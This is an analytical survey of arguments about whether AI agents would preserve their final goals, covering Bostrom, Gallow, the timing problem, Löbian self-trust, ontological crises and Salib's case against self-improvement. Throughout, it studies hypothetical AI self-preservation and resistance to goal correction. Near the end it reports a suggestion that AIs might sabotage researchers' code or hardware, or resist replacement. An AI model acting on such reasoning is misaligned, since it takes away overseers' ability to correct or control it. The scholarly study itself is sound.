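Bostrom considers goal preservation in a sense more fundamental than survival for software agents. A program can move to another computer or make an exact copy of itself, so a particular body or running process need not matter much to it. If a paperclip maximiser had to choose between being deleted while an exact copy carried on elsewhere and surviving with a new goal, it should choose deletion, because it should expect that to produce more paperclips. Bostrom suggests that it might sometimes make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies, memories or abilities. He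 thinks this seems strange to people because survival is usually one of their final goals.

The argument works best for an agent with only one final goal, because the agent has no other goal that could be better served by giving that one up. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a critique of arguments that AI systems will resist being switched off, points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. The same is true of keeping a goal. Someone who wants to be a concert pianist and also wants a peaceful life might do better on balance if the first ambition faded. Whether such a person has reason to protect the ambition depends on how much weight each aim has, which Bostrom's reasoning does not settle.

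The phrase "less of what it now wants" is also ambiguous. Bostrom writes of increasing the chances that a goal is realised, while a paperclip maximiser would naturally look at the expected number of clips. These two measures can favour different choices. Suppose the machine has an even chance of making four million clips or none if it keeps its goal, and is certain to end up with one million if it gives the goal up. Keeping the goal gives the higher expected number, two million, but giving it up gives the better chance of reaching at least a million. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. The paperclip machine doesn't need one when it faces an ordinary threat to its goal, because losing the goal is worse on either measure.

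### When it pays to give up a goal

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its own final goal. One is when other agents can see its goals. An agent may miss out on a good deal because its partner does not trust it to deliver. It could win that trust by adopting a final goal of honouring its past commitments and letting the partner check that it has done so. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the same example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts. Bostrom adds that agents that can change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

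An agent may also have reason to change its goals to please or spite other agents that simply care what those goals are. It may have wishes about its own goals, too, such as a final goal of becoming an agent motivated by compassion. A complicated utility function also takes up memory and computing time. A machine that has stored elaborate rules for valuing gold paperclips may delete them to free up space if it is almost certain that it will never come across any gold.

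These cases are all consistent with the idea that the agent judges by its present goal. The agent that binds itself to its contracts expects this to get it more of what it already wanted, and the one that deletes the rules about gold expects to lose almost nothing. In the inequality, C is at least as large as K once the agent has counted everything. The agent that wants to become compassionate is a little different, because having the new goal is part of what it wants, not just a way to get it.

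In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things are. If the agent believes that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe, it might adopt a final goal of helping them, because its doing so would be evidence that they had done the same. But Bostrom notes that it could get an equivalent result by always acting as if it had that goal. Similarly, an agent that can convincingly behave as though it cares about its contracts with other agents often has less need to start caring about them. Actually changing its goal becomes much more useful when others can read its code and see the difference.

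People seem to let their final goals drift without much concern. Bostrom thinks this might often be because they do not know exactly what those goals are. People also sometimes change their goals knowingly. For example, someone who does not particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may value becoming someone who cares in this way, or may value the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring the new goal with them. These explanations are consistent with the argument that an agent that knows its goal will protect it, but they may not be true of every parent. Perhaps many people do not evaluate their futures by a fixed standard at all.

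### An ultimatum and a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips

In an extreme example from Häggström, the paperclip maximiser gives up its goal. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the maximiser. The kidnapper can read the maximiser's source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will build a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, and make sure that the heap lasts. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it promptly rewrites its goal.

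The kidnapper must be able to read the maximiser's code, because otherwise the maximiser could pretend to obey and go back to making paperclips later. The kidnapper also has to guarantee the heap, because the maximiser will have no reason of its own to maintain the heap once its goal has changed. And the maximiser has to understand that it has a goal, that another agent can see this goal, and that rewriting it is a way to get paperclips. An agent without a self-model could not make sense of the offer, even though accepting it would serve the agent's goal well.

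Whether the maximiser accepts also depends on what it might achieve by refusing. Suppose it believed that refusing gave it a small chance of escaping and making 10²⁰ paperclips, a thousand times as many as the heap contains. It should then refuse if it put the chance of escape above one in a thousand. A maximiser with access to a galaxy's worth of metal would be much harder to persuade than one with a single factory.

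Häggström points out that the example works under both evidential decision theory and causal decision theory, the two classical approaches. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects. Under either theory, the agent should obey because doing so leads to more paperclips. He thinks the example probably fails under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach. An agent following this theory chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure will output everywhere, including in the mind of anyone who predicts it. Blackmailers who can foresee that it will refuse have no reason to threaten it. But the ultimatum combines a threat with an offer, and an agent that ignores threats could still accept a good enough trade.

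Häggström concludes that a superintelligent agent would rarely or never revise its final goal, except in special situations where it has to account for other agents' choices. "Rarely" seems right for a machine with no rivals, but offers and threats about goals could be common in a world where many powerful systems can inspect one another's code. Two of Bostrom's exceptions, the resources needed to store a goal and an agent's wishes about its own goals, do not require other agents.

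### What an agent with random desires would do

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tests the argument with decision theory. He first separates what is useful for an agent to have from what is rational for it to pursue, a distinction that Bostrom conflates. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he would have to give up time that he values more than the money and would probably fail anyway. One might reply that a superintelligence could get most things with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this reply relies on an unstated guess about the agent's desires.

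Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. Her desires are a function D that gives a number to every way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her better. He assumes that she has desires, that they are drawn at random from the space of all such functions, and that she is ideally rational, meaning she picks the act with the highest expected value of D. He then specifies a decision and asks how likely she is to pick each act. An act is "convergent" if her chance of picking it from a menu of n acts is better than 1/n.

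Some desires will always be exceptions to the trend. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. In his example for goal preservation, Sia's only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pushing it changes her goal to pushing the right one. Pushing the right button gives her the goal of pushing the left one. To be sure of never losing her present goal, she would have to push the right button every time, which means she would never act on that goal.

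On average, however, he does find a bias towards desire preservation, as Bostrom conjectured. He also finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that give the agent more options later. He finds no bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources as such.

The standard is weak. In a choice between two acts, it requires only that Sia be more likely than not to pick the favoured one. In a choice among ten, a probability of 11 per cent is enough, so she could meet the standard and still pick something else 89 per cent of the time.

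A simple calculation, which is not Gallow's own, shows how random desires can produce such a bias. Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or swap them for a new random set, and later she chooses X or Y. If she cares only about whether X or Y happens, keeping her desires is always better, because her later self will then choose the one she prefers. With new desires, her later self would choose it only half the time. But under a random function D, the values of X and Y can also depend on whether she changes her desires, so there are four outcomes to consider. Suppose each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1. Sia keeps her desires if the better of the two outcomes with the old ones is worth more than the average of the two with the new ones, and the probability of this is 17/24, or about 71 per cent. With ten options at the later stage instead of two, the probability rises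 above 99 per cent.

The strength of the bias therefore depends a great deal on the decision. Gallow acknowledges that he has a natural way to assign probabilities to Sia's desires but knows of none for the decisions she might face, so interpreting the results that depend on the decision requires further assumptions about which decisions a superintelligence will typically face.

The calculation also shows why Omohundro and Bostrom could be more confident. Their typical agent cares about paperclips or digits of π, and not about whether it changes. An agent with random desires nearly always has some preference about the change itself, and about half the time it favours the change. Engineers do not choose goals at random, and Gallow considers it a fair objection that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. He sets the objection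 aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe, though he finds more support for goal preservation than for most of the other items on Bostrom's list.

### The timing problem

Gallow assumes that a rational agent judges its future by its current desires. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as means-rationality. Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want their conclusion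 to cover agents with any final goal, including agents that would never ask whether their goal is good.

In one of Southan and colleagues' cases, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents her with it. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to drop it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, so she does not fail to eat it then. By Tuesday she no longer has the goal, so means-rationality does not require her to accept the cake. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has. If that is right, an agent can give up its final goal without ever being instrumentally irrational.

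Southan and colleagues claim only that an agent would not be irrational if it didn't keep its goal. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent can be perfectly rational in keeping its goal for that reason. They do not predict that AI systems will drop their goals, and their argument does not cover accidental changes or agents that keep a goal because they cannot change it.

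Their argument also shows a weakness in the story about Gandhi. He presumably believes that murder is wrong, which may give him a reason not to become a murderer that has nothing to do with means and ends. Readers who share his belief will find his refusal obviously right. But the instrumental convergence thesis also covers agents with no moral beliefs, so its defenders cannot rely on Gandhi's. Considering well-being can mislead in the same way. A person may be less happy after giving up a goal, which may be a good reason to keep it, but Southan and colleagues assume an AI that has no well-being to lose. Ronya's cake is a better test because so little depends on it.

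### Dropping a goal while still having it

Critics reply that Ronya makes her decision on Monday, when she still has the goal. They adapt another of the paper's cases to make the point. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up with no interest in the wall. According to the critics, she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that without the button it never will be.

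Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to achieve its goal. Marian would be irrational to give away her paint on the first evening. But they make an exception when the means she will lack is the goal itself, because she will no longer have the goal when she fails to achieve it.

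It is hard to see why that should matter. Whether Marian gives away her paint or leaves the button alone, she foresees a half-painted wall and chooses it while she wants a blue one. She will mind the next day only in the first case, but her goal was about the wall, not about whether she would mind. The critics add that means-irrationality is the failure to take the necessary means, and that failing to reach the goal is only what tends to follow. The philosopher John Brunero, discussing Sergio Tenenbaum's book *Rational Powers in Action*, makes the related argument that people can be instrumentally irrational about something they intend even before they have begun to act on it. He is not writing about agents that change their goals, but if he is right, one can fault an agent for how it treats an intention now, without waiting to see whether it fails.

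Much of the dispute turns on how an agent counts what happens after it has dropped its goal. Southan and colleagues allow that it may judge the future by its present goal and yet treat a failure as irrelevant if it will no longer have the goal by then. That is a possible standard, but it is not the only one, and the verdict changes with it:

| How the agent counts what happens after the change | Verdict on dropping the goal | Who reasons this way |
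|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | Irrational, unless dropping the goal serves that goal | Realistic agent |
| By the goal it will have then | Allowed, and attractive if the new goal is easier to satisfy | Hedonistic agent |
| A failure matters only if the agent still has the goal when it happens | Allowed, but nothing recommends it | The agent that Southan and colleagues defend |
| Only the next step matters | Allowed if it costs nothing at once | Short-sighted agent |

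The timing problem differs from the theorem about hedonistic agents, though some readers have taken it for another version of that theorem. A hedonistic agent has a reason to swap its goal for an easier one, whereas Ronya gains nothing by dropping hers. Southan and colleagues claim only that dropping it would not be irrational.

Another reply appeals to what a goal does. On the usual understanding, a system has a goal if some mechanism in it leads it to choose the actions it expects to bring the goal about. Dropping the goal is an action, or the result of one. If the mechanism is working and the system can foresee the consequences, it will estimate that dropping the goal leads to a bad outcome, so it will not choose to do so. Someone who says she has the goal of finishing a report, but would happily drop that goal if the idea occurred to her, does not seem to have much of a goal. On this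 view, Southan and colleagues have described something that only looks like a goal.

They use a broader definition, on which a goal is an end that an agent intends to bring about. They do not want to assume that a superintelligence would care about its goals the way people care about theirs. That is reasonable, since Bostrom himself warns against projecting human motives onto machines. But the reply about mechanisms does not depend on human feelings. A chess engine has none, and it still rejects any move that its search shows to be losing. The reply does assume that the mechanism takes an action's distant results into account and scores them by the present goal. A system could have a working mechanism that did neither, and in the whisky experiment Rainbow DQN learned to take a drink that spoiled its later moves.

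Other critics suspect that the timing problem arises only for agents that do not look ahead. Suppose a machine cares only about the number of paperclips it makes in the next step. It can choose between two actions that each make ten clips, one of which also changes its goal to baking cakes. Both actions satisfy its goal equally, so it may pick either. If it cares about the total over its lifetime, it will prefer the action that keeps its goal, because a machine that bakes cakes makes no more clips. Looking just two steps ahead is usually enough to create this preference. An agent that cannot look two steps ahead probably could not do much, including rewrite its own goals.

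A far-sighted agent may still find some changes harmless. A machine with the goal of making paperclips without killing anyone could drop the ban on killing if it were certain that killing would never help it make more paperclips. It would lose nothing by its own standard, since it would expect to behave exactly as before. People who relied on the ban might object, particularly if the machine turned out to be wrong about the future.

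Southan and colleagues reply that their argument does not depend on how far ahead an agent looks. They hold that even an agent that sees its whole future clearly would be permitted to drop its goal. This seems to be a correct reading of their argument, so the point about short-sighted agents does not refute it. That point does show that a designer would have to do something unusual to get an agent that both looks far ahead and acts on such a permission.

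### What rationality requires and what an agent will do

Southan and colleagues address only whether it would be irrational for a machine to drop its goal, not whether the machine would do so. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict what the machine would do, which depends on how it picks its actions. If it always picks the action that its present goal ranks highest over a long future, and if it correctly predicts its own later behaviour, it will keep its goal in ordinary circumstances. It will do this even if dropping the goal would be rationally permissible, just as a chess engine plays the move with the highest score even if another move would also be reasonable. Conversely, even if Marian's critics are right about rationality, a machine with a poor model of itself may quickly lose its goal.

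The objection is a bigger problem for the ambition of the original argument. Bostrom hoped to predict some of what a superintelligence would do from its skill at choosing means, while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. If means-rationality permits an agent to drop its goal, that skill is not enough to make the prediction, and we also need to know how the agent values a future in which it wants something else. One reply is that the agent makes the choice while it still has the goal. That seems to me too strong to dismiss, but it succeeds only for agents that count the distant future and whose goals are about the world, such as a blue wall or a number of paperclips.

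Defenders of the argument have reasons to expect agents of that kind. People are roughly like this about the things they care about most, current AI systems show some signs of it, and nobody has a good plan for building a very useful system that works differently. Southan finds this reasoning plausible, but its conclusion is narrower and rests on more assumptions. It is about the machines that people are likely to build, and evidence about those machines could overturn it. Rationality may permit a machine to give up its goal, but that does not much help a designer who wants the machine to accept correction. The designer would have to change how the machine scores the future in which its goal is different.

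## Keeping a goal while learning and self-modifying

An agent that wants to keep its goal may still fail to. Researchers call an agent reflectively stable if it would leave its goal unchanged even when it could examine and rewrite itself. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has this property in theory, because it always finds the best action and never has to rethink what the world contains. A real machine would make small errors in planning and would hand control to later versions of itself that it could not fully predict. It might also discover that the things it cared about do not exist, or conclude that the surest way to keep its goal was to stop improving itself.

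### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined how well the theorem about realistic agents holds when the agent is only nearly perfect. They kept the model in which an agent picks its next policy along with each action, and studied four kinds of imperfection. For each, they calculated how much value the agent could lose from step t onwards, compared with the best it could still achieve by its original standard. With a discount factor γ, the loss cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), the highest total utility possible.

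| Agent | What it gets wrong | Largest possible loss from step t onwards | Can the loss grow with t? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimiser | Picks actions worth up to ε less than the best | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1−γ) | Yes |
| ε-misaligned | Scores each step up to ε too high or too low | 2ε/(1−γ) | No |
| ε-ignorant | Misjudges the probability of what it will observe next by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | No |
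| Impatient | Uses a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*), where k is the number of steps in which γ halves a reward | No |

"Ignorant" here means wrong about the environment, whereas Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent is wrong about its own later actions.

Only the ε-optimiser can get steadily worse, because of discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ when measured from the first step. An agent that tolerates errors of size ε may therefore accept a plan that loses ε/γ^(t−1) when measured from step t, and this loss grows exponentially with t.

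The paperclip machine from the earlier example makes 0.8 clips per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so its future is always worth 8 clips. Suppose it tolerates errors of up to 0.1 clips. It would not stop production today, because it would lose all 8 clips. But a policy that stops production after 42 steps reduces the value of its future by 8 × 0.9⁴², which is just under 0.1 clips from today's point of view, so the machine may install that policy. After the 42 steps, its later self stops production and loses the full 8 clips. A machine with the same tolerance that could not rewrite itself would calculate at that point that stopping would lose 8 clips, and would continue production.

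With a discount factor of 0.99, the machine would have to look more than 660 steps ahead before an end to production seemed to matter so little. Heavier discounting makes the weight given to future production decay faster.

Agents that optimise perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge do not decay in this way. They install only policies that are optimal by their own standard, and their later selves use the same standard. They can still lose a lot of utility. For example, an agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99 prefers seven steps of full utility to full utility at every step from the eighth onwards. Under the correct discount factor, this choice loses about 86 of a possible 100 units of utility. The agent would make the same mistake at every step even if it could not modify itself.

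Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that most such agents may do much better. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human ever corrects it. Their bound for the ε-optimiser is an average over what the agent might observe, so even a tiny tolerance for error lets the agent install a policy that is disastrous after one rare observation.

They leave open whether an agent would be more reluctant to rewrite itself if it knew how error-prone it was. In their model this knowledge would not necessarily help, since the agent's reasoning about its own errors would contain errors of the same size. I think it matters more in practice why the agent discounts at all. If its designers care only about the discounted total, they lose only 0.1 clips. If they added the discount factor because planning for the distant future takes too much computation,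 they will care very much about what happens after 42 steps.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that rewrites itself is building another agent and putting it in charge. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve further ones, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. They found that Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, obstructs the most straightforward way of building such an agent. This difficulty became known as the Löbian obstacle.

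Let T be a system of axioms and rules that is strong enough for arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". The obstacle then arises as follows:

1. The first agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action serves its goal G.
2. It considers building a successor that uses T and follows the same rule.
3. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it does not know what they will be. It knows only that if the successor takes an action b, then T proves that b serves the goal: □(b → G).
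4. To approve the successor, it needs the conclusion b → G itself. So it has to reason from "T proves this" to "this is true", which is the principle □φ → φ.
5. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ for some claim φ, then T also proves φ. So T can vouch for its own proofs only where it has already proved the claim in question. If it vouched for all of them, it would do so for "0 = 1" too, and would then prove that 0 = 1.

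The proof of Löb's theorem needs three conditions, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as axiom K, axiom 4 and the rule of necessitation. Necessitation means that if T proves φ, it also proves □φ. Axiom K allows the step from □(φ → χ) and □φ to □χ. Axiom 4 is □φ → □□φ. The proof also uses a self-referential sentence ψ equivalent to □ψ → φ. From this equivalence and the three conditions, T proves □ψ → □φ. If T also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, so it proves □ψ by necessitation, and φ follows from □ψ and □ψ → φ.

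The obstacle arises even if the successor is no cleverer than the first agent, such as an exact copy or the same agent tomorrow. The agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if T can prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, and after enough generations the agents could prove very little.

*Löb-Safe Logics* extends the problem from proof to knowledge and belief. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same three conditions and become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the obstacle and still defensibly model human-like knowledge and belief.

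Other work kept ordinary proof but changed what the agent has to prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes accepting one particular judgement from certifying in advance every judgement that a second agent might ever make. Delegation requires the second, which is harder. The paper also describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The decline into weaker and weaker systems is therefore avoidable, at least in a formal model.

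Hibbard doubts that the problem matters much for real machines. He notes that recent AI succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. A proof about the physical world also depends on assumed probabilities about what the agent will observe and whether its memory is reliable. He argues that because these assumptions are arbitrary, a proof about the environment is no more trustworthy than a statistical estimate. Defenders of proof answer that errors accumulate. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goal, a machine that rewrites itself a million times has a 63 per cent chance of corrupting it at least once. Proof could reduce the risk from faulty code, but not the risk from an inaccurate model of the world.

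### Self-trust with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle but does not show that an agent would trust itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility would never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, introduced by Wei Dai. Under this theory, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Such an agent should have little reason to rewrite itself to bind its later choices. In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. If rewards depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it thinks, then a policy that includes self-modification can do no better than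 one that produces the same behaviour without it. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because the single calculation makes all the choices, so the agent never has to trust a later self.

The other version chooses its response to each observation separately, which is closer to what a real machine could do, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice and asks again, this time telling it that this is its second choice. The agent gets $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it probably picks red the other time, it will pick red this time too. An agent that knew it had this weakness would have a reason to rewrite itself, so any proof that an agent won't rewrite itself must assume that such failures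 don't occur.

In Demski and colleagues' main theorem, the agent does not know what it will do later, only that it will choose by the same decision rule. This kind of trust suits a machine that expects to become smarter, but the theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change only one response and cannot trigger other self-modifications. The agent must also value a choice it has not yet worked out as highly as it would after working it out. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

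A more realistic theorem would need an agent that is uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described such a reasoner in 2016 in their theory of logical induction. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it can prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities as it computes more. In classical probability theory, a rational agent never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose it money. A reasoner with limited computation can't meet that standard against a bookmaker who has done more mathematics. In logical induction, the standard is that such bets should not be easy to find, judged by both the computation and the length of the description they need.

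Demski and colleagues start from logical induction because it handles some of the reasoning an agent must do about itself, but they list two problems with using it here. First, a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that does what its earliest self would have wanted is acting on nearly arbitrary beliefs. Second, at any moment a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of them. The agent therefore cannot directly assign a probability to its own state of belief. The researchers suggest repairs but do not yet have a theorem that uses them.

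Many current systems rely on tests instead of proofs. An AI agent proposes a change to its own code or prompts, and an automated gate, such as a test suite or a second model, accepts or rejects the change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. They construct a program that runs the gate on itself, then gives the wrong output if the gate would accept it and the right output if the gate would reject it. The result also holds for gates that use randomness and are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

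Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their basic result is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can decide about other programs. They also show that running a test of limited length on a finite list of proposals recovers a guarantee, but only about the test score. They construct a series of updates in which each update raises the test score and lowers the true score.

An agent that cares more about its goal than about improvement can keep out every bad change by using a gate that rejects all changes. A less extreme gate could accept only changes it can verify, but it would miss good changes that it can't verify. The theorem does not show how many good changes such a gate would miss in practice, or how often a proposed program would depend on the gate's verdict.

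### When the words of a goal stop referring

An agent could solve all these problems and still be unable to apply its goal after improving its model of the world. Peter de Blanc called this an "ontological crisis" in a 2011 paper. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states in its model, and its designers may define its utility function in those terms. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the function may be undefined for the new states. The agent then cannot plan until the function is extended to cover them.

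De Blanc proposed that the agent translate its goal from its old model into the new one. The agent looks for a correspondence between the old states and the new ones under which actions have effects as similar as possible, then values each new state as it valued the corresponding old states. This should work well when the new model is a more detailed version of the old one. For example, a robot that used to divide a corridor into four cells and now divides it into eight can still find the end where its charger is. Translation is much harder when nothing in the new model behaves like the thing the agent valued.

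The physicist Max Tegmark gives an example of this. In Tegmark (2014), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the designers of a machine give it the goal of maximising the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it tries to make people more compassionate and get them to go to church more often. Then it arrives at a complete scientific understanding of human consciousness and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark asks what it would do now, and the answer depends on how the machine stores its old beliefs:

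- The new model may simply replace the old one and count zero souls in every outcome. All actions then score the same. The machine still has its goal, in the sense that the utility function is unchanged, but the goal no longer favours any action.
- The machine may keep the old model as an unlikely hypothesis. Suppose that building churches would save 1,000 souls if there were any. When the probability of souls drops from 0.9 to 0.001, the expected gain drops from 900 souls to 1, but actions that save no souls still gain nothing. The machine goes on building churches because of a theory that it considers almost certainly false.
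- The machine may translate "soul" into the nearest thing it can find. If it picks a person's memories and character, it may try to copy people into computers. If it picks the comfort people get from believing in heaven, it may spread the belief.

The usual argument for goal preservation does not help much with the third option. The machine would judge each translation by its present goal, but that goal does not determine which translation is correct.

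Tegmark thinks that any goal we state in today's terms could also become undefined, including "maximize the meaningfulness of human life". He argues that only goals stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are sure to stay well defined. Nobody has found one that is also desirable. A superintelligence with a goal of this type would probably achieve it better without us.

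He may be too strict in holding that a truly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. A machine needs only to rank the options it has, and vague concepts are often good enough for that. Better physics is also less likely to undermine a goal about paperclips than one about souls. It would describe a paperclip as a pattern of atoms without showing that paperclips don't exist, though the machine might have to decide whether a bent piece of wire on another planet counts as one. The risk that learning will undermine a goal therefore varies from goal to goal, and it seems greatest for the goals that people would most like to give a machine.

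Tegmark describes a second threat to a stable goal. A machine that models the world well will eventually model itself, and may then examine its own goal and decide to subvert it. He compares this with how people treat the "goal" of their genes. Our ancestors evolved rough substitutes for the goal of passing on their genes: a desire for sex, and a taste for sweet food that kept them from starving. Although people now understand this, they use contraceptives and drink diet soda rather than maximise their number of descendants, because they are loyal to the substitutes and find the genetic goal rather banal. A machine might come to see the goal its programmers gave it in the same way.

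The comparison supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Tegmark draws. People who use contraception are acting on the desires they actually have. They are not giving up a final goal, since most of them never wanted to pass on their genes in the first place. The example shows that an optimising process can produce an agent whose final goal differs from what the process selected for, and that this difference can remain even after the agent learns about the process. That is a serious problem for the designer, but the agent has not examined its own final goal and dropped it, and it could still guard that goal carefully.

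### Self-improvement as a threat to the goal

An AI may decide not to build a successor if it cannot be sure that the successor will share its goal. The law professor Peter Salib argues this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He reasons that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that a superhuman AI would threaten people. Most accounts of AI risk assume instead that a capable AI would improve itself as soon as it could, since greater ability helps with almost any goal.

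He imagines a paperclip-making system, AI1, that considers building a more capable AI2. AI1 could copy its programmed objective into the new system. But if the objective rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, AI2 will be a stronger competitor for the same metal. AI1 might try to avoid this by giving both systems a shared objective, or by retraining itself so that it becomes AI2.

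Salib thinks this would also fail because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns in training to pursue something that merely went along with reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, which were always scarce during training. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, AI1 may have been rewarded for making clips but learned to value bending metal. AI2, trained on the same rewards, might discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting. AI2 would then be better at the programmed objective but disastrous for AI1, because it would use up metal that AI1 wants to bend. AI1 cannot simply copy its own goal into AI2, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

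Whether an AI would hold back from self-improvement depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a more capable system with its own goals. Salib works out what would happen for each order in which these abilities might appear.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Starts improving, then stops until it solves alignment | Moderate |
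| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause | High |
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Alignment, risk, improvement | Improves without a pause | High |
| Alignment, improvement, risk | Improves without a pause | High |

He considers the third order by far the most likely, because most people can follow the argument that a more powerful AI could be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, if the AIs can influence it. The orders in which alignment comes first look dangerous, but they are likely only if alignment is easy, in which case people could expect to solve it soon themselves.

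Salib considers several ways an AI might improve without taking this risk. It could run millions of exact copies of itself, all with the same goal. He objects that if the goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend", each copy is a rival, and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. The AI could also build faster hardware and leave its code unchanged. He concedes that this is less risky for the AI, but thinks people might notice it building a chip factory, and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities.

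The reply about copies works only for goals that refer to the agent itself. The usual paperclip maximiser's goal does not depend on who makes the paperclips. If that goal is also explicit, so that the agent can read and copy it, most of Salib's argument does not apply, though the agent would still have to verify its successor's reasoning. The argument fits trained systems with opaque goals much better. It also assumes that the system has a self-model, since without one it could not represent the risk that its successor would lack its goal.

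An AI that saw the danger of losing its goal might still accept it. Suppose AI1 expects to make a million paperclips if it stays as it is, 100 million if it improves and its goal survives, and none if it improves and its goal doesn't survive. Improving is then worth the risk as long as the goal has more than a 1 per cent chance of surviving. AI1 might do better by waiting until it has solved alignment, but only if waiting loses few paperclips. Waiting could lose many if people are about to replace AI1 with a newer model. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete systems and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason for them to improve themselves sooner.

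Competition raises a similar problem. Several AIs might each prefer that nobody improved and still race one another, as companies and countries do now. Salib hopes they could avoid a race by showing one another their code, or because there would be only a few of them at first. They would also have to stop people from building better systems, which he suggests they might do by adding bugs to researchers' code or damaging their hardware. AIs that hold back from improving themselves would therefore not necessarily leave people in control.

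### Letting goals change at a controlled pace

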